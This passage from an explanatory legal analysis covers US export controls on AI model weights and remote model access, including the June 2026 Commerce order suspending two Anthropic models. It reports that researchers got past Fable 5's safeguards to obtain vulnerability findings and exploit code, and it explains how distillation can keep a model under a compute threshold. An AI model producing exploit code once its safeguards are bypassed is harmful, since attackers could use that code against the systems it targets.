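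But a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The web version of the press release had "announced" a rescission while the PDF had "initiated" one, and the department told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. In August the AIA exception for weights was still in the federal regulations, as the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows.

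Pillsbury, another law firm, advised clients in the spring to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA and a future administration might view those transactions differently.

The November 2026 chip regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), "formally rescinds" the Diffusion Rule and states that it "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 is among the provisions removed. A few parts of the Diffusion Rule survive, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips, but they concern hardware.

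Since November 19, 2026, 4E091 has had no legal force for new exports. Closed weights that match no other entry on the control list are EAR99. The repeal came in an interim final rule, which binds immediately, but BIS may revise it after reading the comments. The repeal does not by itself settle Pillsbury's concern about earlier exports, though a prosecution under a rule that the government disavowed for 18 months would be surprising.

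For a closed American model above the threshold, the change looks like this:

| Where the developer sends the weights | Diffusion Rule, as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A British company with a secure data centre | No application needed if the AIA conditions were met | Ordinarily no licence |
| An Indian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Ordinarily no licence |
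| A Chinese company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | A licence only if the recipient or use is restricted, or if BIS has sent a letter |
| A public download page | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The third row is surprising, because the government has spent years trying to keep advanced AI chips away from China. In practice, a leading developer would be unlikely to sell its weights to a Chinese company, and if one tried, BIS could stop the sale with a letter, provided officials learned of the deal in time.

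The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was such a letter. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. At the time, 4E091, the entry on model weights, was in the regulations but not enforced. It would have been poorly suited to restricting use of the models, because customers used them on Anthropic's servers and never received the weights. Mayer Brown called the department's grounds for a worldwide requirement of this kind "without precedent".

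### How a model reaches 10²⁶ operations

The threshold in 4E091 depended on the amount of computation that went into training. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Training takes about four more operations per active parameter to work out how that parameter should change. The formula counts active parameters because many large models use only part of the network for each token.

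Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the model over the threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer could export the weights anywhere that an EAR99 item can go. The two models would probably behave much alike.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate text produced by a larger one, is a bigger problem for such a threshold. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion active parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens of the larger model's output. Its training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the threshold. A strict regulator might also count the work of producing the text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁵ for the larger model. The total, 2.6 × 10²⁵, is still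 about a quarter of the threshold.

A smaller, distilled model will usually be weaker overall, but it may keep much of a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, if the developer chooses the training text to preserve that skill. The rule's provisions on modified models don't clearly solve this problem, because a distilled model can have entirely new weights. BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover many harmless models.

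Developers can calculate a model's training computation before training begins, which is an advantage over a test of dangerous abilities. They cannot calculate the result of the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 in advance. A public computation threshold is easier to comply with, but also easier to game. A rule could use computation to decide which models officials should test, and the test results to decide which weights need a licence.

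### Routes still open under ECRA

BIS could restore a control list entry for model weights at any time under its general power to maintain the list. Two narrower routes might suit a technology whose risks officials are still trying to understand.

The first is section 4817 of title 50, the emerging-technology provision. The text published by GovInfo requires the president to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and others. They must identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that existing lists of critical technologies do not cover. According to PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, the agencies must draw on sources including classified intelligence, public information, advice from expert committees and information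 from government reviews of foreign investments. They must also weigh how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would hold back American research.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department sets the controls. The State Department then proposes them to the international groups that coordinate export lists. If those groups do not agree, American officials must decide whether to keep the controls without them. Unlike most of ECRA, section 4817 calls for public notice and comment, so developers and outside researchers could challenge a threshold like 10²⁶ before it took effect.

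The drawback is that this process takes years, while developers replace models every few months. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had criticized the department for taking little action beyond two requests for comments in the years after ECRA passed.

The other route is quick and temporary. BIS can place an item in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for things that are not on the control list but perhaps should be, while it decides between a permanent entry and EAR99. In January 2020 BIS used the series to require a licence, for every destination except Canada, for certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. A listing ordinarily lasts a year, but BIS can extend it. A listing for weights would give officials time to test a new kind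 of model. It would also have to name a category of item, which would give other developers more warning than a private letter to one company.

### Why published weights are free

The EAR do not apply to "published" software or technology. Section 734.7 defines this as software or technology made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a website that anyone can visit. A developer that puts its weights on an open download page therefore needs no export licence, even if people in China or Iran download them. It is less clear whether weights count as published if the developer approves each download or forbids users to pass the files on, since those are restrictions on dissemination.

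Because the Diffusion Rule excluded open-weight models, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil but could publish the same file to the whole world without one. King & Spalding noted that in January 2025 no known open-weight model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, so the exclusion had little effect at the time. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there was little point in restricting them when a more powerful model was free to download.

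### Could BIS narrow the exclusion without Congress?

Probably, at least on paper. The exclusion for published material is in the regulations, and the same regulations explain that they do not define the limits of the government's legal authority, only how far the government has used it. BIS has narrowed the exclusion before:

- Some encryption software remains under the EAR after publication unless its source code meets conditions that include notifying the government. The distinctions can be fine. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, while the same code on a disk is inside them.
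- Since 2020, files for making a gun have remained under the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

The gun provision is the closer precedent for AI. It covers only files that a machine can turn directly into a weapon, not general information about firearms. BIS could write a similar exception for ready-to-run weights from models with specified cyber or biological abilities. Because of the procedural exemption, it could do so without asking for comments first.

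However, BIS may not use ECRA to regulate exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects from regulation. IEEPA lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, but it protects "information or informational materials", except for some items under national security controls. A developer would argue that a published file of numbers is information. The government would answer that weights are closer to a working machine, as it might with the gun files. Whether publishing weights is protected speech is a separate constitutional question.

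A narrower exclusion would mostly affect American companies. An American developer would need a licence before posting covered weights, and an American hosting platform might need one before letting foreigners download them. The platform might need a licence even for Chinese models, because everything located in the United States falls under the EAR unless an exclusion applies. But the Chinese developer could post the same weights on a server in China, and ECRA gives BIS no obvious power to stop an American from downloading them, since that is an import.

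MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks restrictions could still work. He proposes mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models and a ban on those that fail. Critics object that nobody can recall published weights. He replies that most people get them from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these companies. He concedes that determined criminals would still find copies, but says ordinary businesses would not use them. A ban on domestic use goes well beyond export control and would need a new statute under the test used earlier.

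*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a 2025 Just Security essay, makes the opposing case. It argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who each user was, which would end open release as people now practise it. Foreign governments could get around the checks through theft or intermediaries, and the controls would do nothing about misuse at home. The essay proposes instead to assess each model separately and limit the most dangerous ones, such as those that could help design a biological weapon, to vetted researchers. Like MacCarthy's proposal, this would keep some models from ever becoming freely available. The two disagree mainly about whether a rule can do any good after release.

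### Do controls achieve much when foreign models are close behind?

ECRA's statement of policy states that American controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that officials should limit such controls to specific security or foreign policy interests. The Act also requires a process for judging whether a foreign product is comparable in quality to a controlled American one.

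By that measure the case for controlling weights has weakened since 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the most worrying field, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

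These figures weaken the case for restricting American open weights in particular. If the leading open model is Chinese, a licence requirement for Ergo would deny foreign users a weaker product than the one they can already download. It would also send customers who wanted an American alternative to Chinese developers. The argument would change if an American company were about to publish a model with a dangerous ability that no available model had. Just Security makes the same point in terms of marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what a particular attacker can already get. A foreign intelligence service may have strong models of its own, but a small criminal group may depend entirely on what it can download.

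The figures suggest that a control on closed weights would delay foreign developers by several months. In cybersecurity that can be valuable, because it gives defenders a head start like the one Anthropic offered with Mythos. A delay of half a year would help less against a biological weapon, since vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to develop than a software patch. A control on weights also would not stop foreign developers from closing the gap by distillation, because they can train on a model's answers without getting its weights.

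The Diffusion Rule also aimed to protect weights stored abroad from theft, a purpose that depends less on foreign competition. American companies copy their weights to foreign data centres to serve customers there, and spies could steal those copies. King & Spalding quotes BIS's aim that the most advanced American weights should be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". Unlike an ordinary export ban, a licence condition can require guards, encryption and staff checks at a foreign site, but it cannot stop someone from breaking into a server in California. Now that 4E091 is gone, those safeguards depend on the companies and their contracts unless BIS imposes them some other way.

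*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The regulation that abolished 4E091 also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) describes this as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy at home.

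Chips are in some ways easier to control than weights, because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and nobody can copy them in minutes. But chip controls work slowly, by making the next foreign model harder to train. They don't affect open models that people have already downloaded, and a model trained with fewer chips may still be capable enough to cause harm.

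## Is letting a foreigner use a model an export?

Letting a foreigner use a model is probably not an export under the rules as BIS has explained them since 2009. The customer sends questions and receives answers over a network, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to stop every foreigner from using two Anthropic models. It lifted the order before any court had ruled on it, so whether the department has this power is still unsettled.

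### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with the company's strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

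Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign national. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*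 (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 26 he lifted some of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original ban. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were but could not know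 every member of the public who might use Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Lutnick said the two weeks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, in Fortune).

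The June 30 letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models. It had shared models with government testers by agreement for nearly two years, but would now do so knowing that the government could restrict exports again.

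### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's position is that Amazon had found a serious flaw in the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking ability. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the government had reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Some of the concern came from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept an earlier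 Mythos model from general release because of its hacking skill, and Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards.

Anthropic maintains that the finding was minor and the response far out of proportion. On the night of the order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique reveal a few simple, known flaws, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Before release, testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. Anthropic later tried the Amazon tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that the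 government's standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side has published, and it is strong evidence against the idea that this bypass gave attackers something new. It is weaker evidence about what a persistent attacker might have got with a similar bypass, which may have been the officials' real concern. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the company did not acknowledge the exploit code until June 30. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat, so it doesn't let readers check Anthropic's account against the government's evaluation. Anthropic also reports that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did think that of the old safeguards,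 it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to come down within hours.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The quick settlement suggests otherwise, since an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 offline for much longer.

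### A private letter with a very wide scope

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter. ECRA allows the Commerce Department to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence (U.S. Code, *Title 50*, 2021).

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department regularly sends such letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment about particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often follows. The June letter was unusual because it named no customer. It applied to every "foreign person", which in ECRA means anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, as well as foreign companies and governments.

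An is-informed letter still needs a legal ground for the licence requirement it announces. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, on emerging technologies.

### Military intelligence in Toronto

Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries or serve their purposes. The bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Applicants face a presumption of denial.

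Canada isn't on that list, yet the ban covered a Canadian who used Fable 5 to edit a contract. The rule's reference to "diversion" gives the government a partial answer. The rule looks at where an item may end up, even if the exporter first sends it elsewhere, and it covers the listed services "wherever located". A Russian officer can open an account from Toronto under a false name. If Anthropic cannot tell that officer from a real Canadian, every foreign account carries some risk.

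But this argument supports an order to check customers' identities better than it supports a ban on all foreigners. It requires BIS to read "specific exports" to mean all exports, which would leave the list of countries with no purpose. The argument also doesn't apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company knows. And an American front company could have opened an account for the same Russian officer, yet the order did not restrict Americans.

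The rule's definition of a military-intelligence "use" also does not clearly cover breaking into a foreign computer network. It covers developing, making, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of an intelligence service. BIS could avoid this problem by relying on who the user is instead of what the user does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the two models would enable.

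### The emerging-technology power

Section 4817(b)(1) matches the form of the order much better. It requires the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies, and it expressly allows interim controls in the form of a notice to one person. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The problem is with the steps required before a control is imposed. Title 50 of the U.S. Code limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which means technology identified through the interagency process with public comment. In setting the level of control, the department must also consider which countries are already under restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A single licence requirement for the entire world shows little sign that the department considered either factor.

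On June 18 four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had completed the process that section 4817 requires, what evidence supported the finding on military intelligence, and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had sought a voluntary fix before issuing the order, and what the department would need to see before it restored access.

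Kessler answered some of this at a House hearing in July, where he testified that the letter went through no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. That is a fair reading of section 744.22(b), which mentions no other department. In section 4817, however, Congress made identification by several agencies a condition of the power, and his answer does not address that. The section attaches interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified, though the government could argue that an "interim" control is useful only if it can come before the process has finished. Unless the agencies had already identified models like these, the order depended on the military-intelligence rule, and it did not follow that rule's list of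 countries.

At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary review of new models. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". No official has said more plainly that a compulsory power backs the voluntary scheme. Kessler spoke after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, so his answer is not evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI in June.

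### What did Anthropic export?

Both of Lutnick's grounds apply only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Rozenshtein identifies three things Anthropic might have exported by serving foreign users: the model's weights, particular answers, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, but a control on weights would have missed nearly everyone the order was aimed at. The people affected would have been Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick instead named the two models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify the item for which these models were "necessary",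 as ECRA's definition of technology requires.

### When an answer is controlled technology

If a user in Moscow asks an American model how to build a controlled radar component and gets a usable design, technical information has left the country. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers this, because the definitions depend on what the information is, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

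The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote that essay, tested whether models produce such material. They worked with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. They asked public models from four leading American developers about several categories of equipment on the US Munitions List, the department's list of controlled military goods. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks.

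The testers did not build anything, so the test does not show that the answers were correct. It also concerned the State Department's arms rules, whereas Lutnick applied the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use goods. The test is decent evidence that chatbots can produce controlled information, but it isn't evidence about Fable 5.

If an answer can be an export, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items". The essay concludes that this is the company that develops and runs a closed model, since the foreign user is only the recipient. This seems to conflict with BIS's 2009 advice that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce. The comparison is poor, because those customers ran their own programs on their own data and the provider could not see what they were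 doing, whereas in a conversation with Fable 5, Anthropic's model composes the answer.

Civil penalties require no proof of intent, so a developer could be liable even for an answer that a user tricked its model into giving. Developers could not easily prevent this, because an expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the need for a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can fake. The exclusion for published information helps when a model repeats what is already public, but less when it combines scattered facts into something new, and a private reply to one person is not a publication. The Law Reform Institute wants the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and to accept that filters will sometimes fail.

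Rozenshtein thinks this theory could cover some answers about hacking, because information that helps someone develop or use a controlled cyberattack tool may count as technology. If so, BIS could perhaps have ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners a defined kind of exploit code. To ban every answer, including recipes and translations, BIS would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the controlled ones, which depends on the disputed facts of the Amazon report. And if the exploit demonstration was controlled technology, any company's model that could write it for a foreign customer raised the same problem.

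### Does using a model "release" it?

Export controls cover ordinary customers doing ordinary work only if access to a model is itself an export. When the user is abroad, the item must leave the United States by "shipment or transmission". When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, there must be a "release" of technology or source code to that person. The law treats this release as an export, called a deemed export, to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

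Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 does not see its weights, its source code or a description of how it works.

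The treatment of ordinary software also counts against the government. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which the computer runs. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, so an American company can give a foreign employee in the same office a finished program without a deemed-export licence, even where it would need one to show that employee the source code. A customer of an AI service receives less than a finished program.

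The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way, so access can give away part of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and that the regulations exclude object code anyway. This analogy may understate how well distillation works. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a complete ban.

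### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS has also answered the question of remote use more directly, in three advisory opinions to companies that asked:

- In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
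- In 2011 it considered foreign network administrators who might see controlled data that customers had stored. Export Law Blog's *Archive for the ‘Deemed Exports’ Category* quotes its conclusion that the cloud provider is not an exporter and so would not be making a deemed export.
- In November 2014 it considered customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concludes that "there is no export of software" in that case.

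The 2014 opinion addresses the situation most like using a chatbot, in which a foreign user sends data to an American server, software processes it there, and the result goes back. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export.

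The opinions leave the government some room to argue that a foreigner's use of a model involves an export. Latham & Watkins cautions that each opinion depends on its facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. BIS also noted in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology in this context", which supports the theory that a model's answers can be exports. In the 2009 opinion, BIS treated some technical assistance, such as instructions and consulting, as technology that the EAR can cover. A model that explains how to attack a network is arguably closer to a consultant than to a rented server.

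None of this makes access alone an export. In a few concrete cases, BIS's published position before June 2026 works out roughly as follows:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer copies a model's weights to a data centre in Ireland | Yes |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights file in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export to India |
| A customer in Toronto uses the model to edit a contract | No |
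| A customer in Toronto gets an unpublished design for a controlled radar component | Arguably, but only of the information in the answer |

BIS can change how it interprets "export" with little risk of a procedural challenge, but it cannot expand the definition Congress wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on technology transfers to the "mere usage" of a model. Those laws do not clearly allow that extension.

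### Other powers the government might have used

One power in ECRA does not depend on an export. It lets the president control the activities of Americans, wherever they are, that relate to foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this into the regulations in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In 2009, BIS had advised that a similar rule on weapons could apply to a cloud service, provided the company knew the service would directly assist a missile, chemical or biological weapons project. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that in 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that providing access to advanced chips for AI training could need a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries.

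The government could probably have forbidden Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence without treating access to a model as an export. It would have found it much harder to use the same power to stop Anthropic from serving a law firm in Canada.

IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, is broader in some ways. It covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury Department already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. A sanctions order could therefore restrict access to a model as a service, whether or not that access involved a "release".

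IEEPA would still be an uncertain basis for an order like the one in June. It requires a declared emergency that fits the threat. The Harvard essay argues that Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology, is a poor match. That order was designed for imports, and it relies on agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries, which is difficult to do for everyone outside the United States. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

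IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" is a further obstacle. Congress added it to protect the exchange of information with people in sanctioned countries, and a developer could argue that it covers a model's answers. The government would face the same argument under ECRA, which carries over the exemption and repeats it in section 4817 for emerging technologies, although the Harvard essay counts the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack.

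It is unclear how strong the argument is. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt "preexisting" materials, such as a book already written. A model writes its answer only after the customer asks for it, which looks more like a commissioned service. But much of what a chatbot tells people is ordinary information of the kind Congress wanted to leave alone.

### The lawsuit that ended early

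A federal court in Washington nearly had to decide some of these questions after Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The company disputed the department's statutory authority and argued that remote access to a model is not a release and that the order restricted informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement.

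One week later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case before the court had ruled on any of its claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated their settlement out of public view.

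The settlement gave Anthropic its product back without a long lawsuit against its regulator, and it let the department keep a power that a judge might have taken away. Customers gained less, because Lutnick can issue the same kind of letter again and they would then have to start a new case.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives had voted to give BIS the power that the Commerce Department went on to claim in June. Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text of the bill, H.R. 2683, which works mainly by adding "remote access" to ECRA wherever the statute now refers to exports:

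- The definition covers a foreign person who uses an item under American jurisdiction through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. It applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access is enough, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for a crime.
- ECRA's statement of policy and its grant of authority to the president would both extend to remote access.
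- The Commerce Department could prohibit remote access, require licences for it and tell a single company by private notice that it needs one. The exemptions taken from IEEPA, including the one for informational materials, would apply here too.
- The rules on licensing procedure, penalties and enforcement would cover both the foreigners who use an item and the companies that let them.
- The department would have to keep two committees of Congress informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy. It would not need the committees' approval.

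If this had been law in June, the dispute over "release" would hardly have mattered. Lutnick could have determined that foreign use of the two models posed a serious risk and then required a licence by letter. The bill would not have met Anthropic's other complaints. The company had written that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bill sets no technical standard or deadline for a decision, and it provides no right of appeal.

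The bill also does not limit the power to hostile countries. Its definition refers simply to "a foreign person", so a future secretary could apply the power to Canadians, although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access today. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under present law export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". This gives the opponents some support but is not conclusive, because Lawler and his colleagues were worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, only one chamber has passed the bill, and courts give limited weight to what later legislators believe about an older statute. BIS's own advisory opinions are stronger evidence. In 2014 the agency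 found no basis for requiring a licence even when certain foreign governments used restricted encryption software on an American server.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Two senators from each party introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Their version is more specific about its targets, which include the training of models that can help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

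The House's Remote Access Security Act was in the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Baker McKenzie thought that the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Neither firm mentions attaching it to the defence authorisation bill for 2027, although Congress enacted ECRA as part of such a bill in 2018. If the Remote Access Security Act does not become law before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

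## When is it a crime to misuse an AI system?

Under American federal law, misusing an AI system is a crime only when the conduct fits an offence that Congress has defined. Older offences, including hacking, fraud and making weapons, cover most of what a malicious user could do with a dual-use model. They work less well when someone merely asks for dangerous help, or when an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal) does harm that nobody intended.

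### Why a federal crime needs a statute

In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not punish anyone for a common-law crime, one defined by judges' decisions rather than by statute. In 1806 a Connecticut newspaper had accused President Jefferson and Congress of secretly voting two million dollars to Napoleon for help with a Spanish treaty. Federal prosecutors charged its publishers with libel, although no federal statute then in force made that a crime. The Court said Congress "must first make an act a crime, affix a punishment to it" and name the court that will try it. The rule binds only federal courts, and a few states still recognise some common-law crimes.

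Neither a developer's usage policy nor a presidential order can make it a federal crime to send a request to a chatbot. Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. It mentions AI agents specifically but, as the law firm Linklaters points out, creates no new offences.

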